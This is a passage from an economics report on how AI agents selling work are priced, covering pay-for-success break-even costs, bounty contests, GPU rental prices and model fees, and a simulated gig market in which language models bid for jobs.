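So far, every repair has worked. Suppose instead that an attempt costs $1 and the shop owner accepts only half of them, paying nothing for the rest. A seller that makes a hundred attempts spends $100 and gets paid fifty times, so it has to charge $2 to break even. If c is the cost of an attempt and p is the share that buyers accept, then:

break-even price = c/p

When agents are paid only for success, competition pushes the price of a task towards the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. The agent with the cheapest attempts may therefore lose. An agent that spends $1.50 on an attempt and succeeds 90% of the time breaks even at $1.67, so it can underbid an agent that spends $1 and succeeds half the time, which breaks even at $2.

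PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026), an investor research report, applies this arithmetic to July 2026 prices. In its example task, a model reads 60,000 tokens (short chunks of text) and writes 12,000. An attempt with Claude Mythos 5 cost $1.20, which comes to $1.33 per completed task at a 90% success rate, $1.60 at 75% and $1.85 at 65%. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 26 cents an attempt, or 41 cents per completed task at 65%.

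On those figures, the cheaper model wins easily. But they leave out the $17 that PitchBook allows for the cost of a failure. If the seller had to pay that much for every failed attempt, a 26-cent agent with a 65% success rate would need about $9.56 per completed task to break even, while a $1.20 agent with a 90% success rate would need $3.22.

Acceptance often depends on somebody's judgement. One of the coding index's three tests, FrontierCode 2.0, grades an agent's change to a program by whether the program's maintainer would merge it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The other two cover command-line work and technical questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, so the index is only a rough guide to how many jobs a customer would accept. If the scores were acceptance rates, the three coding agents would break even at $11.63, $21.74 and $26.67, and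 the gap between the two cheapest would widen from $5.75 to about $10.

The c/p formula also assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. If the discount code fails for a reason the agent cannot understand, the agent may fail to fix it every time, and another copy of the same agent probably will too. The seller then does best to give up early, and it has to recover the cost of the failed attempts from customers with easier problems.

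### Bounties, where everyone works and one gets paid

Now suppose the shop owner offers a $100 bounty to whoever does the best job of speeding up the checkout page. Even the losers have to do the work, whereas in an auction they only prepare a bid.

Economists usually analyse this with a model by Gordon Tullock, which Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, sets out along with its many variants. In the simplest version, each entrant's chance of winning equals its share of everything the entrants spend. For AI agents, the spending would be mostly compute, used to try more ideas and test them for longer. If one entrant spends x, the others together spend Y, and the prize is V, the entrant expects to make:

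V × x/(x + Y) − x

Spending another dollar raises the expected prize by V × Y/(x + Y)², and the entrant should stop when this falls to a dollar. If there are n equal entrants, the others together spend (n − 1) times as much as each one does. Substituting this for Y gives the amount each spends:

x = V(n − 1)/n²

Each wins one time in n, so its expected gain is:

V/n − V(n − 1)/n² = V/n²

With ten entrants and a $100 prize, each spends $9 and expects to make $1. The winner ends up $91 ahead and the other nine lose $9 each. The job's owner still pays $100, but the entrants together now spend $90 competing for it, and that money goes to the compute suppliers and model owners.

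Corchón shows that entry continues until V/n² falls to what an entrant could earn elsewhere. If V is $100 and an entrant could earn $1 elsewhere, ten agents enter. If it could earn only a cent, which is more likely when other work also pays close to cost, a hundred enter and spend 99 cents each, or $99 in total.

Tullock doubted that contests in real life use up so much of the prize. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, examine several possible reasons, including that there may be few entrants or that luck may matter so much that extra spending does little good. In one of Corchón's variants, where an entrant's weight in the contest grows only with the square root of its spending, ten entrants would each spend $4.50 and expect a profit of $5.50. But that profit attracts more entrants. Cornes and Hartley prove that when entry costs little, the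 combined cost of entering and competing uses up nearly the whole prize.

An entrant can keep its gain for longer when agents differ in ability. Suppose only two agents compete for the bounty, and one gets four times as much out of a dollar of compute. In Cornes and Hartley's model, each spends $16. The stronger agent wins four times in five and expects to make $64, while the weaker one expects to make $4.

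If another seller enters a copy of the stronger agent, the weaker agent can no longer gain by spending anything, so it drops out. The two copies spend $25 each, and each has an expected gain of $25. The original's expected gain has therefore fallen from $64 to $25, and with ten copies owned by different sellers it would be $1. If the original seller had entered the extra copy itself, its expected gain would have stayed at $64, because it would have had no reason to spend more against its own agent.

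Corchón notes that lawsuits and bids for large contracts are also contests, since both sides spend money to improve their chances and only one wins. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to have less pricing power than human ones, except perhaps for work whose quality depends on how much compute the agent uses. That work could be expensive when the stakes are high, but the contest model implies that the seller would spend most of the extra money on compute.

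### Buyers who can compare every offer

Undercutting works only if buyers notice the lower price. Suppose a hundred sellers offer to repair the discount code, but the shop owner has time to read only two offers, picked at random. Each of those sellers has one rival, so the winner's expected margin is 33 cents and the expected price is $1.67. If the owner's AI agent reads all hundred offers, the expected margin falls to a cent and the expected price to $1.02.

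Hadfield and Koh suggest in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that AI buyers could intensify competition because they may find it easier to search and may know more about what is on sale. Shahidi and colleagues add that an agent can request many quotes at once and keep haggling for as long as the compute is worth paying for. They think sellers who profit from customers' mistakes have the most to lose. For example, many people choose phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and an agent could work out which contract would be cheapest.

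Online shopping largely failed to produce something like Bertrand's result, with the same product selling at the same price everywhere, although Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists expected it to. Sellers found ways to make prices harder to compare. A repair service could do this by advertising $1 and charging separately for revisions. Where products differed, easier searching sometimes raised prices, because buyers could find the one they liked best and would pay more for it.

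Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model a market where the buyer's AI can compare quality as well as price. Three firms sell products of high, middle and low quality. A shopping platform carries two of them, and people who shop there without AI give too much weight to whichever stands out more, price or quality. If the platform carries the high- and low-quality products, an AI assistant that also shows people the middle one lowers the prices of the other two. If it carries the high- and middle-quality products, an AI agent that chooses for the buyer can raise both prices. Without AI, people pay too little attention to the difference in quality between these two products, which holds prices down, but the agent gives it full weight. Both prices rise only when the low-quality product, which the agent can also buy, is a poor substitute for the other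 two.

Easier search should therefore lower prices most where the offers are nearly identical, as when copies of one agent offer to do the same routine repair. It may lower them less for work that varies in quality. The effect also depends on how AI buyers choose. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a test shop for measuring how these buyers respond to a product's price, ratings, sponsorship and position on the page. If a buyer's agent favoured the top of the list, the seller there could charge more.

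Sellers can also use AI to flood buyers with offers. Shahidi and colleagues describe this in hiring, where AI has made tailored cover letters so easy to write that employers receive far more applications and find it harder to pick the right person. The shop owner could have the same trouble with ten thousand bids, unless her agent could sort them for less than she would save from the lower price.

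### When the buyer cannot judge the work

Suppose a careful agent spends $1.80 on each attempt at the repair and gets it right 90% of the time, while a careless one spends 20 cents and gets it right 10% of the time. If the shop owner pays only for repairs that work, each has to charge $2 to break even. She still has good reason to prefer the careful agent, because she has to check every attempt. If each check takes $5 worth of her time, she spends about $5.56 on checking per working repair from the careful agent and $50 per working repair from the careless one.

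If the buyer can't tell whether a repair works, she has to pay for whatever arrives. The careless seller then needs only 20 cents, and any careful seller who asks for $1.80 loses the job. Asking for more doesn't prove that a seller is careful, because the careless one can ask for more too. Sellers still undercut each other, but the price now falls to the cost of producing something that looks like a repair.

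This leaves the buyer worse off, even though she pays less. If a working repair is worth $30 to her, an attempt by the careful agent is worth $27 on average and would leave her $25.20 better off after paying. An attempt by the careless agent is worth $3 on average and leaves her $2.80 better off. If bad repairs could also damage the shop, she might stop buying altogether. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the slang for a bad used car.

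AI buyers might solve this problem or make it worse, depending on what they can find out before they pay. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) uses restaurants to illustrate two ways an agent can improve search. It may make searching easier by automatically checking something the customer would otherwise have had to phone about. Or it may make searching more informative by discovering a problem the customer would otherwise have noticed only when the food arrived. An agent that only finds the lowest bid faster would send the shop owner to the careless seller sooner.

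Better information doesn't help everyone if people still make the final choice. In the model by Guo and colleagues, an assistant always recommends the two products that suit the buyer best and ranks them correctly, yet some buyers end up worse off than they were without it. When they see the high- and middle-quality products side by side, they notice the difference in price more than the difference in quality, so they switch to the cheaper one and lose more in quality than they save.

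The owner could leave both the test and the choice to her agent, which could try each repair to the discount code on a copy of the shop and pay only if the code worked. The careless seller would then pay for its own failures, and bidding would bring the price back to about $2. Reviews from earlier customers could also help her avoid careless sellers, but a seller with a good reputation might be able to charge more than $2.

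## What sets the price of compute, and who collects it

This report has so far assumed that the price of renting a server does not depend on how many agents are bidding for work. In practice, sellers can push up the rent when they rent more processors to meet demand. An agent's surplus can therefore disappear either because the price of its work falls to the cost of compute, which benefits customers, or because the cost of compute rises to the price of the work, which benefits the owners of the processors.

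### Why an old lease does not make an agent cheaper

*The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that a one-year contract to rent an H100 processor cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. If one seller signed a contract in October and another in March, and both run the same agent on jobs that pay $2.35 an hour, the October seller makes 65 cents an hour after paying for the processor and the March seller breaks even.

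But the October seller could shut the agent down, sublet the processor for $2.35 and still make the 65 cents. That 65 cents comes from the lease, so the agent itself earns no surplus. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis heard of renters splitting up their clusters and subletting the parts.

A posted price can also be misleading. Companies that rent out processors by the hour tend to keep the same price for long periods, so when demand rises, the machines sell out before the price jumps. By March 2026, hourly rentals of every type of processor had sold out, so a newcomer could not get one at the posted price. Most spending is under longer contracts, and AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year terms, where a single deal can cover tens of thousands of processors.

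### From the rent of a processor to the pay for an hour's work

Zhu's ceiling on the human wage is λ × k × r, where k × r is the compute cost of one agent-hour and λ is the number of agent-hours that match one human hour. An employer uses both people and agents for a task only when they cost the same, so the human wage equals the ceiling wherever both still do the task.

The formula also gives the agent's pay, because competition between sellers of the same agent lowers the price of an agent-hour to k × r.

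Zhu tabulates the ceiling on the human wage at 2024–2025 prices. In the highest case, an agent-hour takes one H100-hour at $5, and a person does as much work in an hour as two agents. The ceiling is then 2 × 1 × $5 = $10 an hour, and each agent earns $5 an hour. In the lowest case, a small model uses a twentieth of an H100-hour, at $2 per H100-hour, for each hour it runs, and it works twice as fast as a person. The ceiling is then 0.5 × 0.05 × $2 = 5 cents an hour, and the agent earns 10 cents an hour.

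Rents have changed since then, and so has the amount of compute a job needs. Suppose the rent rises from $1.70 to $2.35 while better software halves the compute needed for an agent-hour. The cost of an agent-hour then falls from $1.70 to about $1.18. Zhu expects k to keep falling, which would lower both the ceiling and the agent's pay unless rents rose just as fast.

The link to human wages is looser where agents can replace people only in part. Zhu also gives a version for this case:

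W/(k × r) = (α/β) × (agent-hours/human hours)^(1/σ)

α and β are the weights of human and agent work in production, and σ measures how easily an employer can swap one for the other. If σ is 2 and employers use four times as many agent-hours per human hour, the human wage doubles relative to the cost of an agent. People gain because their work has become relatively scarce. The agents still earn only k × r, because sellers can always add another copy at that cost.

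### Work valued by the compute it saves

Zhu takes the rental price of a processor as given, while Restrepo derives the value of compute from what else it could produce. Suppose a computer needs ten units of compute to review a contract, and each unit could produce $3 of output elsewhere. A lawyer who reviews the contract frees ten units, so her work is worth $30. If she wrote product descriptions that a computer could write with one unit, her work would be worth $3. In Restrepo's model, people earn the most in the jobs that take the most compute to reproduce.

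Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or delivering goods, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows. Machines eventually do all types of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only while they charge less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them.

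Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, objects that physical work may need far more compute than mental work. Moravec's paradox is the observation that things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, can take much more computation than things they find hard, such as mathematics. In Bara's example, reproducing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much compute as an hour of mental work, and each type of work accounts for half of all income. Labour's share of income falls from 100% to 50% after about 11 years, when computers take over mental work, and to zero after about 92 years, when they take over physical work. If no amount of compute could do some essential physical job, workers would keep the half of income that goes to physical work.

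Those dates are unreliable. Bara cites an estimate that the world's AI hardware could perform 10²² operations a second in 2025, but then treats 10²² as the total for a whole year. With the correct yearly total, computers could take over the physical work in about six years. The example also has only half a million full-time workers, and a realistic number would delay the date by decades.

Bara also says Restrepo assumes that all tasks cost the same to automate. In the October 2025 version of Restrepo's chapter, the cost varies by task but is always finite. They therefore disagree only about whether some essential work is impossible to automate, or whether compute will stop growing before it can do that work. For agents that sell work online, Bara's objection matters mainly because, if it is right, a large part of the world's income stays with people who do physical jobs rather than with the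 owners of compute.

Restrepo's model also shows how compute could become more valuable for a while. This can happen when processors are plentiful and software is the limit, because a breakthrough that opens up a new type of work can suddenly make every existing processor more valuable. If software can already do every job and only computing capacity is scarce, each new processor goes to a less valuable use than the last, and the value of compute falls steadily.

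### When the cost rises to meet the price

In the invoice example, sellers kept entering and adding servers until the price of a batch fell from $5 to $1.10. Suppose instead that nobody can get another server, and that the existing ones can only process invoices. At $5 a batch, a seller has $3.90 left after costs, so a rival can afford to offer the server's owner a higher rent. Costs other than compute are 50 cents a batch, so the bidding stops when compute costs $4.50, up from 60 cents. The sellers again have no surplus, but customers still pay $5.

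In July 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied this reasoning to software engineers. He wrote that if an H100 processor could run an engineer as good as a human one, it should rent for over $250,000 a year at current market rates for engineers. A rent of $250,000 a year is about $28.50 an hour. That was 15 times the spot price, the price of renting one immediately for a short time, which was about $1.90 an hour. Anyone with software that let them sell the processor's work for $28.50 an hour would be willing to pay more than $1.90 to rent it.

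Several of his readers objected that he had confused value with price. An engineer's work may be worth $28.50 an hour to the employer who needs it most, but many new engineers would also do less valuable work. The rent on a processor depends on the least valuable job that still gets one.

Suppose there are 200 jobs worth $28 an hour, 2,000 worth $10 and 20,000 worth $3. Each job occupies one processor, and there are no other costs.

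| Processors | Jobs that get one | Hourly rent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Half of the $28 jobs | $28 |
| 1,000 | All the $28 jobs and 800 of the $10 jobs | $10 |
| 5,000 | All the $28 and $10 jobs and 2,800 of the $3 jobs | $3 |

Dwarkesh Patel's argument holds exactly with a hundred processors. But with a thousand, a processor that does a job worth $28 rents for only $10, because its owner's next-best customer would pay no more. Agents competing for that job then charge $10, and the customer keeps the other $18.

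Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that skilled immigrants do not generally lower wages in the long run, because there is no fixed amount of work to share out. One reader replied that this holds because human workers arrive slowly and have years to move into new specialities, whereas companies could copy AI workers and redeploy them at once. Another noted that immigrants spend their wages and AI workers do not. That point is weaker than it looks, since the owners of the processors can spend the money instead, though perhaps on other things.

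Even the sceptical estimates allow for a large rise in the price of compute. One reader guessed that the $250,000 a year might fall to $50,000 once agents had taken over coding. That is about $5.70 an hour, still three times the spot price that Dwarkesh Patel started from.

Another reader compared AI with bitcoin mining, where computers compete for a reward that does not grow when more of them join. New machines reduce what each existing one earns until revenue barely covers electricity and hardware. At times the profits went to whoever controlled scarce mining machines or chip-factory capacity. But the reader noted that AI has no fixed reward to divide, so shortages of factory capacity or electricity could keep rents high for longer.

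### What processors rented for

A one-year H100 contract typically cost $2.70–$3.40 an hour in early 2023, according to the price history that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The typical range fell to $1.45–$1.95 in October 2025, then rose to $2.10–$2.70 by April 2026.

Before that rise, most people in the industry expected H100 rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer and more efficient Blackwell processors arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal partly to demand from coding agents, image and video generators, and open-weight models. Agents worked in large groups and used far more compute than earlier chatbots. Supply also tightened. Memory prices soared and server makers raised their own prices by even more, so some companies delayed or abandoned new data centres.

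Agents' costs thus rose partly because agents were popular. SemiAnalysis estimated that AI tools returned five to ten times what they cost, and concluded that rents could go much higher before customers cut back.

Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, follows posted hourly prices for processors of different ages:

| Processors | October 2024 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 and later, such as the B200 | $2.12 | $5.45 | +157% |
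| Mostly 2020–2023, such as the H100 and A100 | $1.35 | $1.60 | +19% |
| Before 2020, such as the V100 | $1.77 | $1.06 | −40% |

The increase for the newest group probably overstates how much any one processor's price rose, because Sarı uses whichever processors were on offer each month, and expensive ones joined the group over time. Hourly rental prices in the group ranged from 72 cents for the RTX 5090 to $9.32 for the B300 in November 2026.

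Posted prices also differ from what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The two figures come from different sets of companies, so the gap is only a rough guide to the discount. At $2.74, if an agent needs one processor-hour per hour of work and is as productive as a human, Zhu's formula gives a ceiling of $2.74 an hour on the human wage.

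Ricardo's theory of farmland helps explain why older processors can keep their value. When there are not enough of the best processors, customers rent worse ones, and the best earn more only to the extent that they do more work. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 study by Ornn, which runs a compute trading platform, partly tests this. On a model that uses all its parameters for every token, a million output tokens cost 26 cents on an H100 and about 28 cents on the older A100. The A100 was slower, but its rent was lower by about the same proportion. The newer B200 did the work for 16 cents, so its higher rent did not fully reflect its speed.

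On a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, the A100 was the cheapest of the four processors at 12 cents, compared with 27 cents for the H100. Ornn warns that these two results come from different set-ups, and that it estimated the A100's cost on the other model. All the costs assume the machines are fully used. In Ornn's more realistic case, which includes idle time, they are two to three times as high.

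Between March and September 2026, the share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74% to 90%, and the spot price rose by 20%, even though suppliers listed 13% more A100s. Ornn does not claim that open-weight models caused this, but the price rise shows that a processor announced in 2020 could become more expensive six years later, while the even older processors in Sarı's index lost value.

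Evidence from the end of 2026 is mixed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus in late November. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that Anthropic had handed back some processors and SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell processors from $15.50 to about $11. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* thought some startups had rented too much.

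Rents were still up over the autumn as a whole. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article of 5 December, gave Ornn's price for a B200 as $8.92 an hour, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis's price rose from $5.52 to $6.62. The article also reported a small, one-off dip in hourly rentals after the US government restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced processors. These reports can all be right, since rents may have risen sharply in September and October and slipped in November. SpaceX's reduced rent was still above both indexes.

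According to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), the price of renting processors rose during 2026 while the price of tokens fell. Better software, cheaper models and lower fees could all have contributed to the fall in token prices. An agent can still cost more to run if it uses more tokens on each job.

### Inputs that nobody can multiply

Barnett explains with a simple production function why wages can fall even when an economy adds machines as fast as workers. Output Y depends on labour L, capital K and land T:

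Y = A × L^a × K^b × T^c, where a + b + c = 1

A is the level of technology, and each exponent measures how strongly output responds to its input. In a competitive market, the wage is a × Y/L, the extra output from one more worker. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of m while land stays fixed, output grows by a factor of m^(1 − c) and the wage falls by a factor of m^c.

Suppose c is 0.1, and AI multiplies both the workforce and the capital stock by 100. Output grows 63-fold, so each worker earns 63% as much as before, while an acre of land earns 63 times as much. Technology would have to make the whole economy 58% more productive to restore the wage. Barnett thinks that could happen for many years, but not indefinitely, because there are physical limits to how productive technology can become.

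If the workers are agents, nobody will pay more to run them than the wage their work earns, so a falling wage limits the rent that processor owners can collect. In this case the money goes to landowners and energy suppliers. Korinek and Suh likewise conclude that shortages of things nobody can reproduce may make a fall in wages worse.

Barnett suggests that in the short term, companies may add AI workers faster than the railways, factories and other equipment those workers need, which would make each worker less valuable. Dwarkesh Patel expects processors to be the scarce input, which would raise their value. Both can be right about different kinds of work. Writing software needs little besides compute, so the price of software could raise the rent of processors. But an additional agent that schedules trains adds little value once there are enough agents to schedule every train.

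Processors look hard to multiply over the next few years. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel (no relation) in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026) that he expects the industry to add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing capacity in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, measured by the electricity it uses. Making the most advanced chips takes machines from the Dutch company ASML, which need mirrors from the German company Carl Zeiss. He expects ASML to be making only about 100 of these machines a year by 2030.

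Dwarkesh Patel found this hard to believe. He estimated that $6 billion invested in factories would produce another gigawatt of processors every year, and that each gigawatt could earn tens of billions of dollars a year, so he thought somebody should pay for more mirrors. Dylan Patel agreed that suppliers would expand eventually, but thought companies at the far end of the supply chain would take years to recognize the demand, and every company along the way would have to expand as well.

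The high rents therefore seem to be a temporary result of scarcity. If suppliers catch up with demand, rents should fall towards the cost of making and running processors, just as the price of handling a batch of invoices fell to $1.10. The limits on land and energy that Barnett describes would then matter more.

### The model owner's fee

If the model's owner charges a fee of f per agent-hour, each agent-hour costs k × r + f to run. Zhu notes that the value of a model's parameters appears as a markup on compute, so the ceiling on the human wage becomes λ × (k × r + f). A high fee gives human workers some protection because it makes the agents they compete with more expensive.

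Dylan Patel estimates that a megawatt of compute costs $10 million to $15 million a year. Anthropic's revenue from the compute it uses to serve customers has reached an annual rate of $50 million per megawatt. According to SemiAnalysis, 50 megawatts powers about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors. On those figures, customers pay Anthropic about $11.90 per processor-hour. The compute costs $2.40 to $3.60, which leaves at least $8.30 for Anthropic. These are an analyst's estimates, not company accounts, and the $50 million is a peak, but they suggest that the amount left for Anthropic can be more than twice the cost of the compute.

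Fees have also been negative. About a year earlier, according to Dylan Patel, developers were selling tokens for less than the compute cost, and their investors covered the loss. Anyone selling an agent's work could then run the agent for less than the market price of the compute it used. Low prices for that work partly reflected the investors' subsidy, so they were not good evidence that competition had reduced prices to cost.

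A developer can earn a large margin on each task and still make little profit overall, because much of the fee pays for the next model. Dylan Patel estimates that developers use about 40% of their compute to serve customers and 60% for research and training. On that split, a developer with 100 megawatts would earn $2 billion a year at the peak rate from the 40 megawatts that serve customers, and spend about $1.3 billion on all 100. At $35 million per megawatt, which is closer to Patel's estimate for current revenue, it would earn $1.4 billion and have only about $100 million left for staff and everything else.

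The most a developer can charge depends on the customer's next-best option. Suppose an open-weight model needs three processor-hours for a job that a closed model does equally well in one. At $2 an hour, the open model costs $6 to run and the closed one costs $2, so the closed model's developer can charge a fee of almost $4 on top of the compute cost. At $20 an hour, the models cost $60 and $20 to run, and the fee can be almost $40. Higher compute prices then benefit the developers of efficient models as well as the owners of processors.

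It would do the opposite if open models used less compute. One of Dwarkesh Patel's readers argued that open and Chinese models tend to be smaller and to give more intelligence for the money, so running ten copies of one might be a better use of hardware than running one copy of a leading closed model. Another reader replied that ten copies of the better model can solve some problems that a thousand copies of the cheaper one can't. Which model makes better use of the hardware must depend on the job, and for easy jobs it is the small one.

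Ornn compared 11 open-weight and eight closed models and found that the cheapest open model with a comparable score on a general test of intelligence completed a task for about a fifth of what the closed model cost. But closed models were cheaper at some scores, and no open model in the sample matched the best closed ones. Open-weight models therefore cap fees for routine work at a low level, but the developers of the strongest models can still charge a lot for the hardest jobs.

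Customers of open-weight models can also choose between suppliers. In September 2026, Ornn counted 18 to 22 companies offering each of several popular open models on the marketplace OpenRouter. The highest price for each model was still 1.8 to 5.6 times the lowest, partly because the services differed in reliability and capacity.

Hosting these models has been profitable too. Dylan Patel said anyone could rent a rack of GB300s, download an open model and free software to run it, list it on OpenRouter and earn more than the compute cost. He added that these profits had already begun to push up the price of compute. Some of the hosts' profit therefore went to the owners of the racks.

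A developer can also shrink its own advantage by holding back its strongest models. Dylan Patel noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were doing this because of safety concerns and regulation. Rivals could then catch up with the models already on sale, which limited how much the two companies could earn per megawatt and how much they could bid for more compute.

### Who ends up with the money

Suppose an hour of engineering work is worth $28 to a customer. An open-weight model needs two processor-hours to do that work, and the best closed models need one. Suppose also that there are no other costs and that many sellers offer every available model.

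| Processor rent | Models on sale | Price | Processor owners | Model owners | Agents' sellers | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Open only | $4 | $4 | $0 | $0 | $24 |
| $2 | Open and one closed | $4 | $2 | $2 | $0 | $24 |
| $2 | Open and two rival closed | $2 | $2 | $0 | $0 | $26 |
| $10 | Open only | $20 | $20 | $0 | $0 | $8 |
| $10 | Open and one closed | $20 | $10 | $10 | $0 | $8 |
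| $10 | Open and two rival closed | $10 | $10 | $0 | $0 | $18 |

The agents' sellers get nothing in any of these cases, because they can all offer the same thing. If only one closed model halves the compute used, the price stays the same and the model's owner keeps the saving. If a second developer offers an equally good model, the customer gets the saving, but neither developer recovers its training costs.

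Processor owners may have to pass some of their share on to their suppliers. If a processor costs $2 an hour to own and run but rents for $10, the $8 difference is economic rent. Dylan Patel expects Nvidia and the makers of memory chips to see that difference and raise their own prices. Memory makers had already raised theirs quickly, while TSMC, which manufactures the most advanced chips, had raised its prices slowly and kept less of the gain.

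The price of compute also depends on when the contract is signed. Most companies find a customer before they build a data centre, because lenders want to see a signed contract, so they agree on a rent before anyone urgently needs the machines. SpaceX built first and could then charge Anthropic and Google the equivalent of $25 million to $40 million a year per megawatt, two to three times the usual rate. Dylan Patel estimated that SpaceX would recover its investment in about a year at such rents, but he still expected most compute to cost less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027.

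He thought AI users had gained the most, and gave as examples the trading firm Jane Street and Meta, which used Anthropic's models to improve its advertising. He offered no figures for their gains, and Jane Street sponsors the podcast. But his view fits the table, where the customer has the largest share whenever compute is cheap. His view would be harder to defend if rents rose as far as Dwarkesh Patel expects.

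Governments could also take a share. Zhu argues that a tax on compute would at first fall mostly on its owners, because the supply of processors cannot change quickly. Over time, owners would build less compute, and customers would pay more for work done by both agents and people. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing what it earns. Either policy would change who receives the rent on processors, but agents would still have to pay it.

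## What experiments and existing markets show

If the theory is right, agents that bid against each other should end up charging about what they cost to run. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by letting language models compete for work in simulated markets. Some real markets offer evidence too, but in most of them the sellers are people or nobody has measured the sellers' costs.

### Eight models in a gig market

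*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, University of Cambridge, ICML 2026) describes a simulated gig platform called AI-Work. In each round, the platform lists jobs of several types, each with a budget that everyone can see, and each agent either bids or trains. An agent that bids ranks the jobs it wants and names a price for each. An agent that trains earns nothing that round but closes a tenth of the gap between its current skill at one type of job and perfect skill. For example, one round of training raises a skill of 0.5 out of 1 to 0.55, and ten rounds raise it to about 0.83.

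Nobody can observe an agent's skill directly, so the platform ranks bidders by their reputation and their price:

score = reputation^0.6 × (budget/price)^0.4

Suppose a job has a budget of $10, and an agent with a reputation of 0.6 asks for all of it. A rival with a reputation of 0.5 has to bid about $7.60 to get the same score. The platform adds random variation to the scores, since clients have their own tastes, and then matches agents to jobs. An agent can do up to three jobs a round. Good work raises its reputation for that type of job, and recent work counts most.

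In the main experiments, the simulation drew a quality score for each job according to the winning agent's skill, instead of having the agent do the work. This let the researchers run many rounds cheaply.

Eight language models competed for 100 rounds, with 16 jobs on offer in each, against two fixed strategies. The "specialist" went through jobs in a fixed order and bid 90% of the budget, while the "greedy" strategy bid 80% on the jobs with the largest budgets. These are averages over ten runs:

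| Agent | Market share | Earnings | Winning bid as share of budget | Win rate | Rounds spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.0% | $727 | 55% | 93% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | $703 | 74% | 59% | 2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 13.0% | $649 | 78% | 56% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.7% | $587 | 87% | 47% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | $494 | 73% | 53% | 13% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 9.9% | $458 | 79% | 45% | 6% |
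| Kimi K2 | 9.6% | $443 | 76% | 50% | 12% |
| Specialist | 7.1% | $375 | 91% | 34% | 21% |
| Greedy | 5.2% | $284 | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.7% | $212 | 86% | 19% | 0% |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, took the largest share by undercutting every other model. It earned only 3% more than GPT-5, though on these averages it did about 39% more work, measured by the budgets of the jobs it won. AI-Work does not charge agents for inference, so the extra work cost it nothing. If running each job had cost both models more than about 6.5% of the job's budget, GPT-5 would have made the larger profit.

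The lack of running costs also limits what the experiment can show about prices. An agent with no costs makes money at any price above zero, so the undercutting Bertrand described would have continued almost to zero. The agents also had spare capacity. If one agent of each kind took part, the ten of them could have done 30 jobs a round, but only 16 were on offer. Yet nine of the ten won their jobs at more than 70% of the budget on average. Reputation explains some of this, since it counts for more than price in the score, and the agents could not see the bids they had to beat. AI-Work therefore shows that agents undercut one another, but not that their prices converge on cost.

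### Publishing prices and paying for quality

Chiu and colleagues then had the platform publish the winning prices from the previous round, which agents used to undercut each other. Prices fell and stayed lower, and agents trained less. Publishing prices lowered bids under every set of rules for scoring, reputation and learning that the researchers tested. Late in the runs, the average winning bid was 61% of the budget with published prices and 71% with sealed bids. The agents could not talk to one another, so seeing the winning prices was enough to cause the fall.

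In another version, an agent's pay depended on the quality of its work, so an agent that bid $8 and delivered work with a quality score of 0.5 received $4. Agents trained more as the rounds went on, and the average benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the study's scale. Clients gained under every set of rules, but the effect on training was weaker and depended on how the reputation system worked.

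The researchers also wrote a prompt that told an agent to assess its own skill, study its rivals and plan several rounds ahead. In markets where every agent ran on GPT-5, agents with this prompt took 14.3% of the market, compared with 9.7% for agents that reasoned step by step. They also charged slightly more, winning jobs at 82% of the budget rather than 77%. So two sellers of the same model can earn different amounts if one is better at choosing jobs and prices. But the advantage comes from a page of instructions, so it would last only until rivals wrote something as good.

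These better-prompted agents still bid less when clients cared more about price. Their average bid fell from 93% of the budget to 62% as the weight on price in the score rose from 0.1 to 0.9.

To isolate the effect of the platform's rules on inequality, the researchers filled it with 100 agents that acted at random and so had no strategy. The more jobs an agent could do at once, the more of the work went to the agents with the best reputations. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get the same amount and 1 when one agent gets everything, was 0.70 with a single type of job but 0.24 with 64 types, because agents build a separate reputation for each type and can specialise. Language models might reduce the inequality by looking for neglected types of job, or increase it by using a good reputation more effectively.

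### Agents that pay for their own compute

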